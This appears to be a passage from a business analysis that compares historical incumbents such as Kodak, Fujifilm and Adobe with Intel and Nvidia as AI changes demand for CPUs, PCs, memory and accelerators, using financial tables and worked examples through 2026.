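Much of the dip came from timing. Suppose a customer who used to pay $1,500 for a program now pays $50 a month. In the first year the seller receives $600 instead of $1,500, although its costs are about the same. After 30 months it has received the full $1,500, and from then on it earns more than before if the customer stays.

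Adobe changed how customers paid for a product they still wanted. It chose when to end the old version, kept its gross margin at around 85% or more, and did not have to build a new kind of business. Its four-year recovery is therefore a poor guide to how long recovery would take for a firm whose customers are leaving for a cheaper substitute.

### What made replacement fast, slow or impossible

| Case and measure | Peak | Low point | Recovery, unadjusted | Recovery after inflation |
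|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, operating profit | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2016 |
| Fujifilm, profit before tax | Year to March 2008 | Year to March 2010 | Year to March 2019 | Year to March 2019 |
| US recorded music, revenue | 1999 | Mid-2010s | 2021 | None by 2024 |
| US newspapers, advertising revenue | 2005 | Still near its lowest in 2022 | None by 2022 | None by 2022 |

Firms recovered most easily when they controlled something customers still needed in the new business. Adobe controlled its programs, and the record companies controlled their songs. Newspapers controlled their articles, but advertisers wanted readers and could find them elsewhere.

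Fujifilm controlled nothing essential to digital photography, so it had to find new profit in other markets. This took longer, and it was possible only because the company had other businesses, useful skills and a lot of cash when film collapsed. In the worked example's terms, its new profit started well above 2. A firm that starts looking for a new business only when its old one is already shrinking has lost years in which the new profit could have grown.

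Kodak also had businesses in medical imaging and, for a time, medicines, but it sold them. Komori calls the 2007 sale of its healthcare imaging division a "fatal mistake", though he ran Kodak's main rival, and Kodak needed the money.

The size of the legacy profit matters as much as the quality of the new business. Konica Minolta already earned most of its profit from other businesses when it left cameras and film, so it could give up film with only one bad year. It wrote down ¥96.6 billion of assets and made a net loss of ¥54.3 billion for the year to March 2006, but its operating profit rose 23.4% to a record ¥83.4 billion, as The Japan Times' *Merged duo's photo pullout results in loss of 54 billion yen* (2006) reports.

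### Why famous cases give no base rate

Writers compare Kodak with Fujifilm because the two fared so differently. Konica Minolta also made film, but few people outside Japan write about it because it neither collapsed nor became known for reinventing itself. Collections of famous cases leave out most firms like it.

Suppose a new technology threatens 100 incumbents. Ten recover their old profit, ten go spectacularly bankrupt, and eighty shrink slowly or sell themselves to a competitor. An author who picks five of the recoveries and five of the bankruptcies will lead readers to think that half of incumbents recover, when only one in ten does.

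Studying only successful firms also makes it hard to tell why they succeeded. Komori's four production lines look wise because LCDs won. If plasma screens had won, the same decision might now look reckless. An executive who made an equally bold bet and lost is unlikely to have written a book about it.

Nojiri's study has this problem even though it uses company accounts instead of anecdotes. He developed an index of investment in research, equipment and acquisitions, and set the level a firm needs to change its business using the results of Fujifilm and Konica Minolta, both of which he regards as successes. All 22 companies in his sample have data for every year from 1989 to 2015, so none of them went out of business in that period. The sample therefore cannot show how many firms invested just as much and failed, and Nojiri warns that reaching the level does not guarantee success.

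A base rate requires a list of all the incumbents, made before anyone knows what will happen to them. Igami's disk drive records come close because they cover the whole industry. Only about half of the incumbents in them ever adopted the next size of drive, and adopting a new product is much easier than regaining lost profit.

Nojiri counts only four film makers in the world when demand collapsed. Fujifilm and Konica Minolta survived, while Kodak and Agfa-Gevaert went bankrupt or shrank. We cannot estimate the odds of survival for a chip maker or a search engine from four firms that all faced the same technology.

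## Intel and the demand for AI hardware

### What the two kinds of chip do

An AI server contains two kinds of processor, central processing units (CPUs) and accelerators. A CPU runs the operating system and most ordinary programs. Intel sells its server CPUs under the name Xeon. A server CPU has at most a few hundred cores, each of which can work through a long list of different instructions and choose the next one based on the last result. An accelerator has thousands of simpler units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once.

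AI models suit accelerators because most of their computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. CPUs can do this arithmetic too, and some companies run small models on CPUs alone, but CPUs are far slower than accelerators on large models.

Ordinary server processors and AI accelerators therefore compete for the same calculations and the same money. A cloud company with a fixed budget can buy more accelerators if it keeps its ordinary servers for another year.

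An AI accelerator cannot run a server by itself. It needs a "host" CPU to load the data, hand it work, and manage the network and storage. Nvidia chose Intel's Xeon 6 as the host for one of its new AI systems, the DGX Rubin NVL8, according to Intel's first-quarter *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026). Intel therefore earns money each time Nvidia sells one of these systems, whereas Kodak sold no film when Canon sold a digital camera.

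### How Intel came to look like Kodak

Howard Yu, a professor at the Swiss business school IMD, made an early version of the comparison in IMD's *Happy 50th birthday Intel, you look a lot like the next Kodak*, written for Intel's anniversary in July 2018. His main evidence came from smartphones. Apple had asked Intel to make a chip for the iPhone, but it offered less than Intel expected the chip to cost, and Intel underestimated iPhone sales. Phone makers instead turned to designs from the British firm ARM. Chips based on those designs sold for about $10, compared with about $100 for an Intel processor.

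Yu thought the same thing might happen with driverless cars. Intel designed its chips and ran its own factories, so it had very large fixed costs, which it could cover only by selling many chips at high margins.

He was right to worry about the fixed costs, but the next big product Intel missed was more expensive than its own chips. An AI accelerator can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Air Street Press, an investment firm's newsletter, reported in December 2024 that Intel had considered buying Nvidia for $20 billion in 2005 but chose to focus on CPUs. Intel bought the AI chip company Nervana for $400 million in 2016 and another, Habana, for $2 billion in 2019, then closed Nervana in 2020.

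Habana's accelerator, Gaudi, offered more computing per dollar than Nvidia's chips, but most customers did not switch because their staff and programs depended on Nvidia's software. Intel predicted $2 billion of AI contracts over a year, cut the forecast to $500 million and then stopped giving one. AMD also started late, but it stuck to one design and built its own software, which made it a profitable second to Nvidia.

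Intel's experience with AI hardware is almost the reverse of Kodak's with digital cameras. Intel failed in a market that has been extremely profitable for Nvidia, while Kodak led a market in which hardly anyone could make money for long.

In the third quarter of 2024, Intel lost $16.6 billion, the largest loss in its history. Most of the loss came from write-downs of factories, past acquisitions and tax benefits that Intel no longer expected to use. Intel's loss was $3.88 a share, or $0.46 without such items. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had by then reached $35.1 billion, though revenue is not directly comparable with a loss.

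Intel's annual and quarterly results give a better picture of the decline:

| Period | Data-centre revenue, as first reported ($ billion) | Gross margin of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 23.0 | 61.7% |
| 2019 | 23.5 | 58.6% |
| 2020 | 26.1 | 56.0% |
| 2021 | 25.8 | 55.4% |
| 2022 | 19.2 | 42.6% |
| 2023 | 15.5 | 40.0% |
| 2024 | 12.8 | 32.7% |
| 2025 | 16.9 | 34.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 6.3 | 40.4% |
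| Third quarter of 2026 | 7.3 | 43.0% |

Some changes in the revenue column look larger than they were because Intel moved businesses into or out of the segment in 2022, 2024 and 2025. Intel reported that like-for-like revenue fell 15% in 2022 and rose slightly in 2024 and 2025.

AI cannot explain the whole decline. Intel's gross margin fell six percentage points between 2018 and 2021, before the boom in AI spending. Intel had serious delays with new manufacturing processes in those years. AMD, which sells the same kind of CPU, went from almost no sales in the server market in 2017 to about a quarter of that market by the end of 2024. Like Kodak's losses to Fujifilm, the sales Intel lost to AMD's CPUs do not count as losses to the new technology.

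### The recovery in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, Intel's revenue from data centres and AI rose 78% from a year earlier to $7.3 billion, its fastest growth in 15 years. The company's gross margin rose from 38.2% to 43% over the same period, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026).

The next table shows revenue and operating profit for Intel's main businesses in billions of dollars. The first-quarter figures come from Intel's comments for that quarter, the second-quarter figures from Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), and the third-quarter figures from a ZDNet Korea article, *인텔, 3분기 매출 증가에도 주가 급락...PC 침체 4분기 전망이 발목* (권, 2026).

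| Quarter of 2026 | Data-centre revenue | Data-centre profit | PC revenue | PC profit | Factories' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.1 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 2.5 | −2.4 |
| Second | 6.3 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 2.3 | −2.1 |
| Third | 7.3 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 2.3 | −1.9 |

The combined result of the three businesses improved by $1.8 billion between the first and third quarters. The data centre result improved by $1.5 billion and factory losses shrank by $0.5 billion, while PC profit fell by $0.2 billion.

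Intel's net income looks very different from its operating profit because it includes gains and losses from outside the business. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows an operating profit of $1.8 billion for the second quarter but a net loss of $11.0 billion. Most of the difference was a paper loss on shares that Intel had set aside for the US government under a 2025 funding deal. The loss was so large because Intel's share price had risen.

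Intel's net income fell by 18% in the third quarter of 2026, to $3.32 billion from $4.06 billion a year earlier, although its business had improved. The 2025 figure came mostly from outside Intel's operations, in a quarter when it sold 51% of Altera, its programmable-chip business. Operating profit rose from $683 million to $2.52 billion, according to *AI需求推动，英特尔正把部分CPU产能从客户端产品转向数据中心产品* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The operating margin rose from 5.0% to 15.3%, according to Blackwood's *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (2026).

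Some of the improvement has nothing to do with AI. Intel and its subsidiaries employed 82,300 people in June 2026, down from 101,400 a year earlier. Only about 3,000 of those who left went with Altera.

Intel is also still far from its recovery date. Its operating profit peaked at about $23.7 billion in 2020, and at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 it would earn only about $10 billion a year. Its quarterly data-centre revenue of $7.3 billion is 12% above the 2020 average, but US prices rose by more than 25% over the same period.

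### Why AI agents need more CPUs

The recovery in CPU sales comes largely from a change in how people use AI. Accelerators do most of the computing needed to train a large model and to answer simple questions with it. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, also needs CPUs for ordinary computing.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The model, running on accelerators, selects which files to read, and a CPU finds and opens them. The model then writes a fix, and a CPU runs the program to test it. If the test fails, the cycle starts again. CPUs also do the work when an agent searches a database or loads a web page. Some training now works in a similar way, with models attempting thousands of simulated tasks.

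A typical AI server of the early 2020s had eight accelerators and two CPUs. *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) quotes a systems integrator who said data centres for autonomous agents need one CPU for each GPU. At that ratio, eight accelerators would need eight CPUs instead of two, so CPU demand would quadruple even if accelerator purchases did not grow.

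The same executive said his business customers were not yet building such data centres. He hadn't seen the shortages Intel described either, and thought the largest cloud companies were buying everything they could get. The growth may therefore depend on a few very large buyers.

Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, expects AI agents to enlarge the server CPU market fivefold in five years, to more than $200 billion. That would require growth of about 38% a year. Tan has an interest in a high forecast, and not all of those CPUs would come from Intel. AMD sells competing chips, Amazon and Google design CPUs for their own data centres, and Nvidia sells one for use with its accelerators.

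### How much was volume, price or shortage

Intel's executives attributed growth in the first quarter of 2026 to higher volume, higher prices, a shift to more expensive models, and the sale of inventory Intel had previously written down. For the second quarter, they said average selling prices had risen because of the product mix and price increases. They did not say for either quarter how much of the growth came from volume and how much from prices.

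They did forecast "strong double-digit" growth in the number of server CPUs the industry would sell in 2026. If Intel sold 20% more chips in the third quarter than a year earlier, its revenue per chip must have risen about 48% to produce 78% revenue growth. If it sold 40% more, the increase was about 27%.

Factory output allows another rough estimate of the change in revenue per chip. Output from Intel 3, the manufacturing process Intel uses for its main server CPU, rose by around 15% between the first and third quarters of 2026, according to 권. Data-centre revenue rose by 43% over the same period. If chip sales had grown in line with that output, revenue per chip would have increased by about a quarter in six months. The true figure could be quite different, because Intel makes other server chips on older processes and can sell from stock. Data-centre revenue also includes custom chips for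 particular customers, and Martin (2026) reports in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* that revenue from these more than doubled in a year.

Profit figures support the same conclusion. Between the first and third quarters, profit at Intel's data-centre business rose by 68 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Higher prices can produce that result because they add revenue without adding cost, although cheaper manufacturing and lower overheads also helped.

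Intel could have sold more chips if it had been able to make more. Tan blamed three problems: the yield and speed of Intel 3 production, an industry-wide shortage of substrates (the bases that connect chips to circuit boards), and an October explosion at a factory in Israel that killed two workers and stopped production there. Supply had already limited sales in the last quarter of 2025. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel had earlier cancelled factories in three countries and then run out of capacity.

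A shortage limits how many chips Intel can sell but lets it charge more for each. Suppose a firm makes chips for $6 each. In a shortage it sells 110 chips at $13 and earns $770. Two years later, with new factories running, it sells 150 chips, but competition has brought the price back to $10, so it earns $600. Its profit has fallen 22% even though it sells 36% more chips.

Intel expects its enlarged factory in Ireland to start adding output at the end of 2027. Prices may well stay high until then, and Intel has signed long-term agreements with Google and other customers. But part of its data-centre profit in 2026 depends on scarcity, and it is hard to say how much.

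### How AI data centres hurt the PC business

AI raised demand for server CPUs but made PCs harder to sell. Accelerators use very fast memory that takes more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary memory, and AI servers also need large amounts of ordinary memory. Memory makers could not meet demand, so prices rose and PC makers had to charge more for their computers.

Gartner estimates that PC shipments fell by 22.4% to 55.4 million in the third quarter of 2026, while Counterpoint estimates a 21% fall to 57 million, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026). Both research firms blamed higher prices. Counterpoint expects a 27% fall in the fourth quarter.

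Intel's PC revenue fell by only 5%, to $8.1 billion. One reason may be that PC makers had not finished running down their stocks of parts. Intel expected its PC sales to drop by another 20% from the third quarter to the fourth, and thought the whole PC market would shrink by about 10% in 2027.

AI data centres outbid PC makers for memory, which raises PC prices, but many people who put off buying a PC would still like one at the old price. PC sales could therefore recover when memory becomes cheaper. Film sales had no such prospect, because digital cameras took film's customers without using up anything that film needed.

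Memory makers gained most directly. Suppose a company makes 100 units of memory at $4 each and sells them for $5, earning $100. If AI companies bid the price up to $8, it earns $400 from the same output. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's memory chips, and they gain from the higher price whether a chip goes into a server or a PC. PC makers and their customers pay for part of that gain.

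The same competition takes place inside Intel. It plans to convert some equipment in Oregon from its newest process, 18A, to Intel 3, so that lines intended for PC processors can make server chips from the second half of 2027. In the first quarter of 2026, PC demand also exceeded supply, so Intel would have lost PC sales with each production line it moved to servers. By October PC makers were cutting their orders, so Intel would lose far fewer PC sales by switching.

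### Whether the gain exceeds the loss

An incumbent comes out ahead if s × G × (m_new / m_old) > 1. For Intel, s × G is the revenue it gained in data centres divided by the revenue it lost in PCs.

From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, Intel gained $3.2 billion of data-centre revenue and lost about $0.4 billion of PC revenue, so s × G, the ratio of revenue gained to revenue lost, was 8. Operating margins were 42% in data centres and 28% in PCs, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives 12, far above the 1 that Intel needed.

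The fourth quarter looks less favourable. A 20% drop would bring PC revenue to about $6.5 billion, $1.7 billion less than a year earlier. If data-centre revenue stayed at $7.3 billion, it would be up $2.5 billion over the same period. With the same margins, the result would be about 2.2.

Both calculations attribute all of the data-centre growth and all of the PC decline to AI, which is too simple. They also leave out the cost of the factories, which does not fall when PC sales do. Intel forecast revenue of about $15.5 billion and a gross margin of 37.1% for the fourth quarter. That implies a gross profit of about $5.8 billion, down from $7.1 billion in the third quarter. The $1.3 billion fall equals about half of the third quarter's operating profit. The Israeli explosion explains only part of the fall, since Intel estimated the lost revenue at $300 million. Intel's shares fell by about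 20% in after-hours trading.

Intel's share of the accelerator market, s, is close to zero, so its accelerator sales add almost nothing to its profit, even if the market is enormous. Intel has instead gained from Nvidia's growth by selling the CPUs that accelerators need.

### A verdict for each business

| Question | Server processors | PC processors |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI a substitute or a complement? | Both: accelerators compete for budgets but need host CPUs, and agents need more of them | Mostly neither: the harm comes through the price of memory |
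| Does the new product use Intel's input? | Yes, if the buyer chooses Xeon | Not necessarily, since people can use AI services on any computer or phone |
| Can Intel prevent entry? | No, because AMD, Nvidia and cloud companies have their own CPUs | No, because AMD, Apple and Qualcomm have theirs |
| Do Intel's skills carry over? | Yes for CPUs, but not so far for accelerators | Yes for PCs that run AI models themselves |
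| Do old and new compete for capacity? | Yes, for production lines and substrates | Yes, for production lines and above all for memory |

Server processors differ from film because customers still need them after adopting the new technology. AI hardware does some of the arithmetic that CPUs would otherwise do, but the growth of agents makes customers buy more CPUs. The main risk to Intel is competition. If customers choose other firms' CPUs once the shortage ends, Intel's profit could fall even as demand keeps growing.

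AI has reduced PC sales, but so far the loss looks more like a response to high memory prices than the disappearance of the PC as a product. That judgement would change if memory prices returned to normal and PC sales stayed low. Intel's "AI PC" revenue, already two-thirds of its PC revenue, is a weak measure of demand for AI because the label covers most of its new PC chips.

Intel missed an opportunity in accelerators and had very little legacy profit there to lose. Its custom chip business is growing quickly, and it is preparing a new data-centre GPU, but neither yet earns nearly as much as its CPUs.

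Intel's factories are the part of the company that most resembles Kodak. They lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter because their fixed costs are too high for the work they have. Only $411 million of their $6.7 billion in revenue, about 6%, came from outside customers, and some of that was for one-off projects. Unlike Kodak's film factories, they are getting busier and more efficient. The cost of making chips on the 18A process has fallen by about 40% since the first quarter.

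Intel also has the money to wait. Kodak had $862 million in cash a few months before its bankruptcy. Intel had about $30 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and then raised another $23 billion by selling shares. It had needed outside help in 2025, when the US government, the Japanese investor SoftBank and Nvidia all invested in it, according to HotHardware's *Intel Rides AI Wave To Strong Q3 Earnings*.

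Much of this money is going into more factories. Intel has committed to high-volume production on its next process, 14A, in 2028, although it has not announced a major outside customer. If demand for AI chips lasts, the new lines will spread Intel's fixed costs over many more products. If demand fades before the lines open, Intel will have even higher fixed costs, the burden Yu described, and too few sales to cover them.

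## Nvidia and the effect of cheaper AI computing

### The DeepSeek scare

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, cutting the company's market value by nearly $600 billion. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, traced the fall to DeepSeek, a Chinese startup whose V3 and R1 models seemed to rival the best American ones despite costing much less to train. Northeastern Global News' *What is Jevons Paradox?* (2025) puts the computing cost of DeepSeek's chatbot at $5.6 million, compared with around $100 million for OpenAI's latest.

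Many AI researchers doubted that DeepSeek had used as few chips as it said, but investors had reason to worry even if it had used several times as many. Nvidia earned most of its profit from accelerators, and AI companies might cut their purchases sharply if they could do the same work with far fewer.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied on social media the same day: "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. Nadella was not neutral, because Microsoft had invested tens of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure, whose value investors were suddenly questioning, as Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* points out. Pat Gelsinger, who had recently left as head of Intel, also thought the markets were wrong.

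### The Jevons paradox and its condition

In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had not reduced the country's use of coal. The engines made it cheaper to turn a wheel, so factories found more uses for turning wheels and burned more coal. Nadella makes the same argument about AI, with GPUs in place of coal and running AI models in place of turning wheels. But Digitopoly stresses that, by Jevons's reasoning, the use of coal or GPUs could either rise or fall.

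The direction depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant ε and the price falls to a fraction p of its old level, then:

- use is multiplied by p^(−ε)
- spending is multiplied by p^(1−ε)

Spending therefore rises only if ε is greater than 1, meaning that demand grows more than in proportion to the fall in price. The table shows what happens when the price halves. Its last column assumes that the supplier's gross margin falls from 75% to 50%, as it would if the cost of making a chip stayed the same.

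| Elasticity | Use | Spending | Supplier's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | −53% |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | −33% |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | −6% |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | +33% |

With an elasticity of 1.5, customers use almost three times as much, and a supplier that used to sell $100 of chips and keep $75 now sells $141 and keeps about $71, roughly 6% less. To keep $75, it would need an elasticity of nearly 1.6.

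DeepSeek reduced the number of chips needed for a given result, rather than the price of each chip. This is closer to what Jevons described. If chips were the whole cost of an AI answer, halving the chips per answer would halve its price. With the same elasticity of 1.5, people would ask for 2.83 times as many answers, each using half as many chips, so chip use would rise by 41%.

Chips are only part of the cost, however. Suppose they account for half the price of an answer, and the rest pays for electricity, buildings and staff. Halving the chips needed per answer lowers the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, people ask for 54% more answers, and chip use falls by 23%. Chip use rises only if the elasticity is above about 2.4, so Nvidia needs a stronger response from customers than the usual statement of the paradox suggests.

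### Epoch AI's argument and the economists' doubts

Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, argued soon after the scare that better algorithms would raise spending on computing. It estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been falling about threefold each year. Over the same period, spending on AI computing grew more than a thousandfold.

It gives two reasons. Better algorithms make large training runs more worthwhile, so a company that learns to train last year's model with a third of the chips will probably keep all its chips and train a better model. Cheaper AI can also replace other things businesses pay for, above all human work. American workers receive about 60% of national income, while computing hardware accounts for about 0.6%. If AI could do all that work, spending on hardware might eventually rise a hundredfold relative to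 the economy.

Epoch AI does not rely on the analogy with coal. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total consumption, and drivers of fuel-efficient cars mostly save money rather than drive more. US spending on computing infrastructure rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of GDP even though computing kept getting cheaper. One explanation is that customers had as much computing as they needed, just as someone with a good phone gains little from a second one. If AI reached that point, halving the number of chips needed per answer would mainly lead customers to buy fewer chips.

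The thousandfold growth shows that efficiency does not always reduce spending. It is weaker evidence that efficiency caused the growth, because the models were also gaining new abilities and investors were competing to fund them.

Economists were divided. Richeng Piao of Northeastern University expected cheaper AI to increase GPU sales and Nvidia's market power. His colleague Philip Hanser said he did not know whether extra use would offset the savings, which DeepSeek had made mostly in training. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) called it "at best, questionable" that demand would rise enough. It also said DeepSeek was a sign of a more competitive market, in which big technology firms might not earn the monopoly-like profits that investors expected. This doubt about profits is closer to Kodak's experience than the doubt about demand.

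### What happened to Nvidia

The investors who sold in January 2025 were wrong about at least the next two years. The table gives Nvidia's results in billions of dollars. The first three rows come from Nvidia (2025) and the next two from its November 2026 announcement. The forecast comes from TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating profit |
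|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 35.1 | 74.6% | 21.9 |
| July 2025 | 46.7 | 72.4% | 28.4 |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 73.4% | 36.0 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 75.0% | 63.7 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 74.8% | 77.5 |
| January 2027 (forecast) | 130.0 | 71–72% | |

Nvidia's revenue more than tripled in two years, and its operating profit grew slightly faster. The table leaves out a much worse quarter, the three months to April 2025, when Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion of chips it could no longer sell to China and its gross margin fell to about 60%. US export rules caused this, not DeepSeek's efficiency.

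Part of the forecast growth comes from the quarter having 14 weeks instead of 13. Revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, and gross profit per week would not rise. But Nvidia also expects revenue to grow by about 75% in the financial year to January 2028, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). If the gross margin is then 72–73%, as the company predicts, gross profit would grow by roughly 70%.

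Most of the money comes from a few customers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026, which Fortune listed in October, total as much as $740 billion, about 80% more. This spending covers land, buildings, power supplies and other companies' chips as well as Nvidia's products.

### Cheaper tokens and dearer chips

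Nvidia's growth alone cannot show whether cheaper AI increased spending, because AI also became much more capable. The prices businesses pay are a more direct test. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The price Ramp's American customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, partly because AI companies cut prices and partly because customers moved to cheaper models.

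After that 41% fall, customers would have to use 69% more tokens to spend as much as before. The 1% of firms that spent the most cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found in November that use had surged but spending had slowed sharply, most of all at the companies that used AI most. If these firms are typical, demand for tokens in 2026 was not elastic enough to keep spending growing at its earlier pace.

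Nvidia's management drew a more optimistic conclusion from similar facts. Colette Kress, the finance chief who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, told investors on an earnings call that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. According to *英伟达财报电话会* (刘蕊, 2026), a Chinese account of the call, she also said that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had grown 3.5-fold in three months. If buyers there faced the same fall in price, they were spending about 40% more. But one marketplace may not represent the industry, and some of the growth surely came from AI agents becoming more useful.

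Kress also said that GPU rental prices had risen. Some customers were renewing contracts for Hopper, an older generation of chips, at up to twice the original price. Rents can rise while tokens get cheaper if each chip produces more tokens. Suppose a GPU produces 10 million tokens an hour and they sell for $1 per million, bringing in $10 an hour. Better software then triples its output while the token price falls by 60%. The GPU now brings in $12 an hour, so its owner can charge a higher rent.

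Phillips is more pessimistic about the gap between rents and token prices, arguing that lasting profits are unlikely any time soon because AI companies pay more for computing while their customers pay less for the result. Both interpretations can be right for a while, as long as investors and lenders cover the difference. Roytburg notes that Morgan Stanley considered up to $300 billion of bonds vulnerable if token prices did not keep up. Smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, had issued these bonds to build data centres before they had tenants.

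Not everyone agrees that rents are still rising. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden excess of supply. Kress had an obvious interest in choosing favorable examples, and a lasting fall in rents would hurt Nvidia by giving customers less reason to buy new chips.

### Why more photographs could not save film

A digital photograph uses no film, so a twentyfold increase in photographs added nothing to film sales. The use of AI chips equals the number of answers multiplied by the computing each answer needs. DeepSeek reduced the computing per answer, but not to zero, so enough extra answers can make up for the reduction.

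The half-frame camera is a closer photographic parallel to DeepSeek. Olympus released one in 1959 that took 72 pictures on a 36-exposure roll. Film manufacturers would lose sales if its owners took the same number of pictures as before, but would gain if they took more than twice as many. Kodak could have earned good profits even if half-frame cameras had become standard.

Nvidia would face a threat more like the one digital cameras posed to Kodak if people ran their AI on phones and laptops. Those devices usually use other companies' chips, and an answer produced on a laptop needs no accelerator in a data centre. Kahn wrote in 2025 that R1 could run on a laptop, though in practice this meant one of its smaller versions. He thought a laptop might need an hour for a hard mathematics problem that chips in the cloud could solve in seconds.

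Agents make this kind of escape harder because they run for a long time and produce a lot of text. Kress estimates that they account for about 80% of all tokens. They have also revived demand for CPUs, a market Nvidia has entered with its own processor, Vera.

Growth in AI use can help makers of AI chips without helping Nvidia, because several of Nvidia's largest customers now design their own chips.

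### Accelerators designed by Nvidia's customers

Google began using its TPUs in 2015. Amazon has a chip called Trainium, Microsoft has Maia and Meta has MTIA. These companies usually design the chip with a partner such as Broadcom and pay a manufacturer, most often TSMC of Taiwan, to make it. TSMC also makes Nvidia's accelerators, so Nvidia's customers do not need manufacturing skill of their own to compete with it.

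Nvidia's high margin is the main reason cloud companies design their own chips. Suppose Nvidia sells an accelerator for $30,000 that costs $7,500 to make, a gross margin of 75%. If a cloud company can get the same work from its own chips for $18,000, including its partners' profits, it saves $12,000 for each Nvidia chip it replaces. If designing the chip and its software costs $3 billion, the company has to replace 250,000 Nvidia chips to break even, and very few companies need that many.

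Nvidia could keep this customer by lowering its price to $18,000. It would then make $10,500 on each chip, less than half of the $22,500 it made before. A believable threat to build custom chips in large numbers can therefore cut Nvidia's profit even if the customer never does so.

Public cost claims are hard to compare. When Amazon made Trainium2 generally available in December 2024, it said the chip offered 30–40% better performance for the price than the GPU machines it then rented out. Amazon chose the comparison, and the price of its Nvidia machines included both companies' margins. The claim also leaves out what customers must spend to rewrite software they developed for Nvidia's chips. Kahn thought Nvidia had less of an advantage in inference, the running of a finished model, than in training, and that the many programmers who use CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, would not leave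 quickly.

According to Kahn, Nvidia had more than 80% of the market for AI computing in data centres in January 2025, or as much as 98% excluding the cloud companies' own custom chips. If the shares were 80% and 98%, custom chips made up roughly 18% of the market and all other rivals less than 2%.

Use of Amazon's and Google's own AI chips grew quickly during 2025. Amazon opened a group of data centres with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In October Anthropic announced that it would also use up to a million of Google's TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Google had designed the TPU for its own services, but was now supplying it to an outside company on a very large scale.

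Broadcom's revenue from AI products, mostly custom accelerators, was about $20 billion in the year to early November 2025. Nvidia's data-centre business took in more than twice as much in a single quarter. Comparing revenue understates the importance of custom chips, because in the example above, $18,000 spent on them replaces $30,000 of Nvidia's sales.

The companies that design or rent custom chips still buy from Nvidia. Google Cloud was among the first to install Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, and Anthropic has arranged to use more of Nvidia's chips through cloud providers. While computing is scarce, a large buyer may want every chip it can get, so these purchases don't show which chips it would choose if they were plentiful.

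Nvidia has also tried to profit from the alternatives. Its NVLink Fusion technology lets customers put custom accelerators into Nvidia's server racks, so Nvidia can sell them networking equipment even when they use another chip. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a startup with a fast inference chip, and hired Groq's leaders in a deal reportedly worth about $20 billion.

Kerravala argues that the software, complete systems and supply chain around Nvidia's chip protect the company more than the chip itself does. Large cloud companies got Nvidia's Vera Rubin system running in about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous system. Kodak had less protection in cameras, because a newcomer could buy all the parts. But Google also designs complete systems and writes its own software, so Nvidia's advantage is greatest with customers without the money or engineers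 to do the same.

### What would show up first

A growing market could make up for a falling share, as Kahn suggested, but only if margins don't fall too far. Suppose Nvidia has 80% of a market worth 100 and a gross margin of 75%, so it earns a gross profit of 60. The market then doubles, while Nvidia's share falls to 50% and its margin to 60%. Its gross profit is still 60, and all the gains from the market's growth have gone to its customers and rivals.

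Nvidia might lose market share before it gave up much margin. Kress said that all customers pay the same prices. If so, Nvidia cannot offer a discount only to companies that have their own chips. Suppose Nvidia has sales of 100 at a 75% gross margin, and a customer that buys 10 threatens to leave. Losing that customer would cost Nvidia 7.5 in gross profit, while a 10% price cut for everybody would cost it 10, so it should let the customer go. The cut would be worthwhile only if it kept customers who account for more than about 13% of sales.

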